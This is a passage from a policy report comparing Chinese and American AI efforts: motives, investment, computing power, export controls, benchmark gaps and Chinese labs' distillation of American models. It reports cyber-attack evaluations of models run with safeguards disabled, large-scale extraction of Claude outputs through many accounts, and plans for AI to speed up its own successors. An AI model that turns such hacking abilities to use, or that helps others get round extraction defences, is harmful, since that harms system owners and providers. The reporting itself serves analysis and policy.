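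Much of the five-year plan supports Chan's view. In the chapter on applying AI, planners say China will "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications." A separate section covers embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines), including humanoid robots and the places to train them. The planners promise only feasibility studies for the very large computing clusters that an AGI race would presumably require. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of Trivium interprets the plan as an attempt by the government to get more work out of the chips it already has. The government plans to do this by pooling computing power nationally and stopping local officials from building data centres that nobody needs.

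The dispute is partly about translation. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI in the American sense or general-purpose AI, a system that does many tasks instead of one. In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate on the question between a believer and a sceptic. The believer pointed out that the Politburo had used the term in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The sceptic replied that an article in the party newspaper People's Daily later explained the phrase by contrasting it with specialised AI, and added that the technology was in its early stages. The industry ministry then listed the term as a funding area alongside the metaverse, and the projects it described would have used about a thousand chips each.

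The same ambiguity weakens Johnson's use of the AI Plus opinions. The South China Morning Post judged that the State Council stopped short of pursuing AGI in that document, although its emphasis on basic capabilities signalled ambitions beyond immediate applications. Johnson connects the document to AGI by treating agents and large general models as "applied AGI". If that term covers an assistant that books train tickets, Beijing certainly wants AGI, but only in the sense that every government with a digital strategy does. The local programmes are better evidence that some officials want more than useful software, although ChinaTalk's sceptic found that their details were mostly about health care, city management and self-driving cars.

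Chan's evidence has a different weakness, which is that some of what China does reflects shortage as well as preference. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency partly because American export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible to match American computing power. A company that trains small models because it can't get chips may train large ones when it can. ChinaTalk's sceptic partly answered this by arguing that China lacked belief in AGI more than it lacked hardware, since it added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them over many small clusters.

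The documents show that the government puts most of its effort into spreading AI and treats AGI as a research direction worth funding. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, made a similar judgement in the DigiChina forum, noting that AGI got a modest place in the five-year plan and none in the government's 2026 work report. But Johnson is right that Beijing does not see itself as choosing between wide use and better models. In the AI Plus opinions, the State Council also ordered basic research, new model designs and faster work on ultra-large clusters. The five-year plan also lists building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" as a goal under brain science.

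In early 2025, ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case. It said it would change its mind if the government or major investors pooled resources on a radically larger scale and also changed how they talked. By March 2026 the official language had changed a little. The pooling that Schaefer describes is meant to keep existing chips in use for all kinds of users, which is quite different from a national AGI project.

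Plans are also a poor guide to how far an industry will go. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in the 2021 plan. Yet DeepSeek and others came close to the American frontier under that earlier plan. A brief mention of AGI in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese companies will have built by 2030.

### What company leaders say and do

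Several of the people running those companies say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a meeting in May 2026 that the company put AGI ahead of maximising profit and would probably keep its best models open, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. He said computing power was the biggest constraint, and that the main gap with the United States was in resources rather than know-how. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* traces the remarks to a record of the meeting obtained by a Chinese newspaper. DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the record.

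*DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化*, an article in the Hong Kong Economic Journal, describes Liang's route to AGI. He thinks the most important thing missing from current models is continual learning, the ability to keep accumulating experience as a person does in a job. Once models have it, he thinks they can take over more human work and speed up AI research by helping to develop their successors. He expects AI to move into robots only after that. For now, DeepSeek is concentrating on coding and general agents and staying out of video generation.

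This is the recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to limit, and Liang, DeepSeek's founder, apparently regards it as the next stage of the plan. The government has made robots a priority for this decade, while Liang leaves them until after AI has begun to improve itself. So at least one leading laboratory isn't simply following the official emphasis on applications.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has used similar language with a more commercial purpose. According to ChinaTalk, he explained in February 2025 that AGI was the company's ultimate goal because wages make up half of the world's GDP, so a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. That September, in remarks that Johnson quotes, he called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. A year later, at the company's conference in Hangzhou, he predicted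 that machine thinking could become 1,000 times greater than human thinking, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). He introduced a new AI chip in the same speech.

Alibaba is pursuing these ambitions while also competing for customers. Modern Retail's *Alibaba's vision for the agentic era comes into focus* (2026) reports that Wu told investors in March that closely integrating applications with models was "the critical priority." The company expected its AI and cloud revenue to reach $100 billion within five years. It had planned to spend about $431 million attracting people to its Qwen app over the Lunar New Year, partly through a bubble tea promotion that gave away more than 10 million drinks.

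The other leading companies' goals are less clear. By early 2025 Yang Zhilin of Moonshot had called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), had described research on superintelligence and how to control it. Baidu's Robin Li was more doubtful, and said nobody yet knew how to reach that level of intelligence. The companies' work since then is consistent with either view. Moonshot has kept building large general models, most recently Kimi K3. Zhipu has adapted its models to Chinese chips, which helps it win government contracts. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, worked with the manufacturer ZTE on a phone whose AI assistant can operate other apps by itself.

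Founders have reasons to exaggerate, since talk of AGI attracts investors and researchers, and Liang was speaking to investors around the time of DeepSeek's first outside fundraising. Still, his reported decision to forgo profitable side businesses is better evidence of intent than a speech, because it means giving up profit.

Beijing could in principle redirect these companies, but current policy gives them more freedom. The five-year plan gives leading companies more say over which technical path to take in state projects. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the state does not tell companies which models to build. It lowers the cost of the choices it prefers. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese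 processors. These incentives favour Chinese chips and practical uses, but a company that also wants to build AGI can accept them all.

### Which motives would survive an American slowdown

Some reasons for developing AI depend on what Americans do, while others would be just as strong if the United States had no AI industry. None of China's main motives would clearly disappear if the United States slowed down. But some depend more on frontier models than others, and acting on those would do more to help China catch up.

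**Productivity and an ageing population.** In 2017 the State Council listed population ageing among the problems AI should help with. The five-year plan includes a proposal to use robots in sectors short of workers. This motive would persist if America slowed down, because China would still have a shortage of young people. But much of the benefit comes from fitting existing models into factories and clinics, which requires chips and engineers that are also needed to train new models. Beijing will also want to limit its pace, because it aims to keep surveyed urban unemployment below 5.5%. In the AI Plus opinions, it told officials to watch for job losses and to steer innovation towards work that creates employment.

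Chinese AI companies are also competing with each other. DeepSeek raised outside money after years of refusing it, under competitive pressure from ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu. An American law would not bind any of these companies, and each would still fear losing customers and staff to the others. Their rivalry might grow if American models stopped improving and foreign customers started to look elsewhere as a result.

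Competition with one another wouldn't necessarily push Chinese companies to the frontier at the same speed if American releases slowed. They now have to match those releases as well as one another's. With less pressure from the United States, a company could decide to compete on price and convenience for a while. Fundraising might also become harder. ChinaTalk described Chinese investors in early 2025 as wavering between scepticism and cautious optimism, and an American slowdown could discourage them if they took it as a sign that AI was more dangerous or less profitable than they had thought.

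**Regime security.** The 2017 planners wrote that AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and was irreplaceable for keeping society stable. In 2025, the State Council added early warning for public security and precise identification of online information to the planned uses. The party wants to watch China's population regardless of American progress, so demand for these systems would continue. But these systems need cameras, data and reliable recognition far more than superhuman reasoning.

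The same concern for control can slow development. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for rules and a licence before opening it to the public. The Communist Party's worry about chatbot output gives it some reason to worry about systems that nobody can control. That part of the security motive would favour caution, and American evidence that such systems are dangerous might strengthen it.

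**Military use.** The effect of an American slowdown on China's military motive for developing AI would depend on what the slowdown covered. In EUCLERA's translation, Chinese planners promise to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and to improve how the armed forces adopt civilian technology. If Washington slowed commercial laboratories while the Pentagon kept buying drones and targeting software, China's military would face the same opponent and have no reason to ease off. If American military AI slowed too, Chinese commanders would have less to fear but a better chance of gaining an advantage. In either case, the motive would at least persist, and it could grow. The passages on combat forces are mainly about drones, data and networks, for which frontier language models are useful but probably not decisive. That would change if AI became good enough to disable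 an enemy's computer systems on its own.

**Independence from American technology.** American policy has done more to create this motive than any of the others. Chan describes two shocks. The first came in Trump's first term, when his administration stopped TSMC of Taiwan from making Huawei's chips and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The second was the export controls of 2022 and 2023. China had supported its chipmakers for decades, but Chan thinks these measures turned that support into something like a Manhattan Project. The new five-year plan includes "unconventional measures" to secure chips and other key technologies.

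American pressure strengthened China's desire for independence in chips, but easing that pressure may not weaken it. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers, according to Brookings. By then China had companies, subsidies and officials committed to domestic chips, and no guarantee that a later president would keep allowing sales. A slowdown on its own would probably leave the desire for independence as strong as it is now. Amodei's version, which comes with tighter chip controls, would strengthen it. Independence is mainly a motive for making chips, but more chips would eventually let Chinese companies train larger models.

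**Leadership.** The wish to lead appears throughout the official documents, from the 2017 reference to a first-mover advantage to the five-year plan's promise to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition." This motive is the one most directly tied to the United States, and an American slowdown would affect it in two opposite ways. Beijing has often reacted to events. The Politburo took up general AI after ChatGPT came out, and mentions of AI rose from six in one plan to 52 in a later one, while American companies were making AI the centre of technological competition. With fewer American breakthroughs, Chinese leaders might feel less need to respond. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of science policy, has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition."

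China still has a published national goal of becoming the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, and a US slowdown would make that goal easier to reach. Chinese leaders who had no plan to race from far behind might decide the effort was worthwhile if they could take the lead within a year or two. Their incentive would depend on how close Chinese models were to American ones when the slowdown began, and on whether China had the chips to go further.

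## How large China's AI effort is and how close it has come

China spends far less on AI than the United States and has far fewer advanced chips, yet its best models have usually been only about seven months behind the best American ones. The American lead limits how long a slowdown could last, though China could catch up only as fast as its chip supply allows.

### Money

Chan (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, plans to spend a little over $53 billion over three years. The American companies' average is more than $160 billion for the year, about nine times Alibaba's average of about $18 billion a year.

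*US vs China*, a web page that draws on Stanford University's AI Index, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, or 23 times China's. That comparison exaggerates the difference because it leaves out Chinese state money. For example, Beijing has set up a $138 billion venture fund, though it also covers other technologies.

Spending on chips is a better guide than either figure to who can train large models. The AI Futures Project cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. It also estimates that export controls raise the price Chinese companies pay for computing power by about 60%. At that price, their spending buys about a sixth as much computing power as American companies get.

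Chinese companies also have less income to reinvest. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the country's AI industry might not make a profit until 2030, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. More than 1,100 language models compete in the Chinese market, and their makers are in a price war.

### Computing power

According to published estimates, the United States has five to 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Analysts usually convert different chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, an older but still powerful AI chip.

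| Estimate | US advantage | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 5 to 1 | All AI compute in the two countries |
| Epoch AI data, in *US vs China* | 7 or 8 to 1 | Known computing clusters in March 2025: 850,000 H100-equivalents against 110,000 |
| Study cited by Anthropic | 11 to 1 | American compute against that of China's AI sector, if Washington tightens its controls |
| Institute for Progress | 16 to 1 | The leading American laboratories against the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad |

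The count by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, covered only 10 to 20% of the world's cluster capacity. The 11-to-one ratio that Anthropic used in its May paper is a forecast that depends on policy. The Institute for Progress estimate that ChinaTalk used in its December article leaves out chips owned by other kinds of companies. That estimate is the most relevant to who reaches the frontier, because a chip used to recommend products to online shoppers isn't training a frontier model. The national totals would matter more if Beijing ordered companies to pool their chips.

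ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that, as of November 2026, Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in foreign data centres. That is about a fifth of China's total AI compute and a third of its compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, which implies about 6 million H100-equivalents in total and 3.6 million in the large clusters. Anthropic alone was using about 1.2 million at the end of 2025, so the large clusters give all of China's laboratories together about three times what one American company had a year earlier. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative, and in April it put the rented share of the total at more than a third.

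More chips also let a country use its models more. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim, a compute expert at the RAND Corporation, predicted that Chinese models would match American ones but thought the United States could still get more economic and strategic benefit from AI because it owned far more chips to run it on.

### Chips made in China

China's chipmakers have advanced quickly as measured by their share of the domestic market. Nvidia had more than 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 domestic companies had 41%, about half of it Huawei's. Export controls removed much of the competition, however, so their share could rise while the total supply stayed small. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, plans to deliver 500,000 chips, according to Chan.

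These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. An analysis that Anthropic cites compared Huawei's and Nvidia's plans and found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Huawei's share would fall even if its output rose, because Nvidia is growing faster. Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls, but the chips' specifications also show a large gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second. Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion when running models.

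Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring hundreds of chips into one system. This uses more electricity for the same work. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than most countries because it generates about twice as much as the United States. But Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity and that spare power cannot replace missing chips. TIME notes that cheap power would matter more if China got the chips.

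One of the two bottlenecks in China's chip production is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuits onto a silicon wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes but is barred from selling to China. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print each layer in several passes. Each extra pass raises the cost and makes faults more likely, so fewer of the chips on a wafer work.

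China is trying to get around this. Its main chipmakers want to increase advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years, according to a Nikkei report that Chan cites. SMIC, the largest of them, has begun testing a Chinese-built DUV machine. A Shenzhen laboratory has a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Without enough of it, a fast processor sits idle much of the time. Anthropic says China cannot make this memory at scale. Huawei's own version, developed for its Ascend 950DT chip, moves data about a fifth as fast as the memory in Nvidia's Rubin.

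Qian also doubts the argument, sometimes made by politicians, that China's large supply of engineers and data will make up for its lack of chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and their researchers have less compute to test ideas. Laboratories in both countries begin with much the same internet text, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. More of the recent progress has come from later training on specialised tasks, and Chinese laboratories still buy some of the material for this training from abroad.

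### Foreign chips bought, smuggled and rented

The Commerce Department reviews H200 exports case by case and has not approved every application. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sent the applications back without a decision. Approval would have given the two companies about as much compute as China rents abroad, according to ChinaTalk.

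Some chips reach China illegally. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He said that Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres and cloud providers, and that the chips are diverted further down the chain. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly taken part.

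The senators were especially interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled them but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel stopped sales to Megaspeed after Nvidia had trouble inspecting some shipments. The Justice Department is also investigating. Huang's testimony confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't show how many chips it supplies, so any estimate of China's total compute has to include a guess at that number.

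Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia without bringing any into China. Most of the rented capacity that Epoch AI has traced to Chinese tenants is at three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor. Those sites and others on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation, for six leading models. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

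On 16 November BIS issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Anyone who supplies these chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that the centre gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This limit equals about 760 H100s, low enough to cover companies that only run large models as well as those that train them. Existing data centres have 90 days to get licences. To stop smuggling, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

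ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule on rented compute would delay growth in China's computing power. For every 10% of rented compute that the rule actually cuts off, the delay would be slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk's headline estimate of six months would therefore require cutting off about half. The delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter, because Chinese companies can also learn from American companies.

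The rule could easily achieve less. It exempts chips that a company uses only for commercial recommendation systems. The largest operator in Johor gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, whose apps depend on such systems. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company might rent there instead. BIS also has to enforce the rule, and a week after it came out, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to bring Huang back as chief executive. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add more controls.

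Even so, the rule seems to have had some effect within weeks. Tom's Hardware cites Reuters and Bloomberg reports that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Zhipu's delays, and the reported remark by DeepSeek's founder that computing power is his company's biggest constraint, suggest that export restrictions have slowed China. Huang argued a year earlier that they had not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

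### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

These figures describe the raw lead, meaning how long ago American models could first do what Chinese models can do now. They don't show how long China would need to reach today's American level if American companies stopped. scaling01 calls that time the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and notes that it is much less certain, because it depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up research. A country with fewer chips might need more than seven months to make the progress that the leader made in seven.

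The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results suggested the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found that it was closer to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

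The two conclusions differ because the gap depends so much on the test:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
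| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek nearly matches the best American model on the first three tests, where all the scores are high, and falls far behind on the others. The ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench questions are not public, so a company cannot easily train a model to do well on them. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, while CAISI chose its tests before seeing any scores. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. But CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is close to Epoch AI's independent average of seven months.

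A comparison that uses mostly easy tests will make the gap look small, because once the leader answers almost every question correctly, it has little room to improve and the follower can only get closer. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring the gap over several years with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period.

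Some widely reported figures on the gap between Chinese and American models are hard to interpret. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench tests, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's model. The gap was 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. But a 3% gap in scores can represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

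*US vs China* reports that the gap between US and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index was 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023. These figures shouldn't be joined into one trend, because they appear to come from different kinds of tests. The recent figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, while the earlier range appears to come from tests with right and wrong answers. Arena voters may also prefer an answer for its style, and many of their questions are too easy to separate the strongest models.

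Release dates cause a different problem, because models improve in jumps. Suppose the best American and Chinese models both score 150, and an American company then releases one that scores 158. If a Chinese model scoring 151 comes out the next day, it is seven points behind but only one day behind, because the first American model to score at least 151 came out the day before.

Epoch AI's figures show that a gap measured in points can differ substantially from the same gap measured in months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. It also calculates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points would take about seven months, though progress at the frontier may have been faster than that average in 2026.

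Release dates also don't account for models that companies have finished but not released. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to Epoch AI's average and puts the true American lead at about nine months. If Anthropic is right that Chinese companies have also begun to hold back their best models, adding two months is probably too much.

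The gap is also larger in some skills than in others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a general index in July 2026, soon after its release. But it did far worse than the best American models at hacking, an ability with obvious military uses. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests by the British and American government institutes:

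- **Exploiting known flaws.** The models had to turn 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most capable American models gained full control in about 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 never did.
- **Attacking a simulated company network.** The attack took 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models to between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven times for the strongest American models.

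The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what ordinary customers can get them to do. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives that lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which scores highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

### The gap in late 2026

The gap between Chinese and US models seems to have narrowed until about September 2026 and widened since. CAISI had already reported a widening gap in May, but The Decoder pointed out that an independent index showed the gap holding steady. After testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, UK AISI lowered its estimate of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models to four to seven months. It had been six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models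 by a wide margin*.

In September Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models were generally 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also calculated that the length of task open-weight models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would eventually overtake closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Still, Epoch AI had estimated nearly the same gap.

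American companies then released several stronger models. By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth in the general ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Alibaba's Qwen 4 seems to have disappointed users. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models may now be up to nine months behind, partly because American companies have made distillation harder.

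Some of the 18-point difference comes from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse. The comparison also came soon after a major American release, when a gap in points is likely to be largest. A raw lead of about six to nine months fits most of the late-2026 evidence. The November rule can't explain much of the recent widening, because Chinese companies trained their current models before it took effect. If BIS enforces the rule, it will mainly affect models released in 2027 and later.

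If China had to rely on its own chips, its pace would depend on how quickly it could expand production. The Ascend 950DT does about half as many calculations per second as an H100 at the same precision. If the chips that Huawei and Cambricon planned to make in 2026 are about as fast as the 950DT, their combined output would equal roughly 600,000 H100s. That is less computing power than the data centres in Johor and Batam added in the first ten months of the year. Without foreign chips, Chinese compute would have grown much more slowly in 2026.

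Chinese companies could keep developing AI with the foreign chips they already own, and they are good at getting a lot from limited hardware. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs. DeepSeek is also rewriting its software to work with Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. But Anthropic argues that a shortage of chips also slows the search for more efficient methods.

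If Chinese factories met their goal of a fivefold increase in advanced production, and AI chip output rose in proportion, China could make the equivalent of about 3 million H100s a year, nearly as many as it now has in all its large clusters. It would also need enough high-bandwidth memory for those chips, and factories that print each layer in several passes may struggle to produce so many working chips. Chan expects export controls to slow China in the near term but not to halt its progress in the long run. On present evidence, China would probably fall further behind for at least the next year or two if it had to rely on its own chips.

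## How much China's progress depends on American progress

Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones partly because American companies do much of the expensive work first. ChinaTalk calls the benefits of following "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind a leader. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that copying the outputs of American models alone roughly halves China's lag. If that is right, an American slowdown would also deprive Chinese companies of some of the help that keeps them close. But the estimate relies on little data, and Chinese companies have made important advances of their own.

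### What a follower can get from a leader

Distillation lets a follower avoid much of the computing that one stage of training requires. In that stage, reinforcement learning, developers give a pretrained model problems, such as a math question or a bug in a program, and reward successful attempts. This takes a lot of compute because the model has to find good solutions by trial and error. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A rival that trains on the finished solutions gets some of the benefit without having to search for them. The reasoning a model goes through before it answers is especially useful because it can contain information that the answer leaves out, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial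 distillation* explains.

DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. A weak model can evidently learn a great deal from a much stronger one. But the best Chinese models are only months behind Claude or ChatGPT, so they probably have less to learn from each example. DeepSeek also had full access to its own model's reasoning, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI hide the full reasoning of theirs.

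Distillation doesn't remove the need for compute. Drawing on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that laboratories mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and that the big gains come afterwards. IFP also points out in an August 2026 report that the smaller a Chinese model is compared with its American teacher, the less it can learn. Export controls that keep Chinese models small therefore also limit what Chinese companies gain from distillation.

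Followers also learn from published research, and sometimes just from knowing that a method works. DeepSeek, for example, was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. *The Imitation Trap*, published by the newsletter AI Under Heaven, says ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were promising. A source told the newsletter that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. Nobody can say how many months that kind of help is worth. An American slowdown could not undo it, but would mean fewer such discoveries in future.

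Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings where a model attempts tasks and gets a score. Sellers often offer the same material more widely, and for far less, a few months later. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example of two identical laboratories, in which the one that waits pays a tenth of the price, gets the same result and can spend the savings on something else. If American companies stopped buying new material, Chinese companies would have less to buy at a discount. Beren doubts that this would hold them back for long, because China has plenty of experts who could write equally good data. Chinese laboratories prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and less trouble than managing people.

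Researchers who move from the United States to China can also bring knowledge with them. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number now stay there to work, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and writes about AI risk. Few of those who went to American institutions have gone back, so returning staff are probably a minor source of American know-how, although knowledge can also spread when researchers talk to friends at other companies. As more graduates stay in China, its laboratories will depend less on people trained abroad.

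China also depends on American chips, but its access to them depends on export rules rather than on the progress of American laboratories. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. If American laboratories slowed down and the export rules stayed the same, Chinese companies could still rent those chips.

### The distillation campaigns

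Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on copying by Chinese companies. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* attributes more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. In June Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had conducted another 28.8 million since April, according to The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (2026).

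The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, were much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the counts by company:

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | more than 151 million | May to July |
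| Moonshot | about 3 million | more than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | none | more than 3.4 million | June and July |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | accused, no total reported | |

Anthropic also accused Xiaomi and SenseTime. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping months, so they can't be added together.

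DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train its small model. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of that number, but Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times the 800,000. An exchange isn't the same as a training example, since one programming session can involve many exchanges, but by the summer at least one Chinese company had enough material for a very large training effort.

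According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the material to train three versions of its Qwen model, and also used Claude to help build its training systems and do research on model design. Using an American model for research is a further kind of dependence, beyond training on its output. Anthropic also says that Moonshot passed some customers' questions to Claude and displayed the answers as if they came from Kimi. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* puts these relayed requests at almost 300,000 over ten days.

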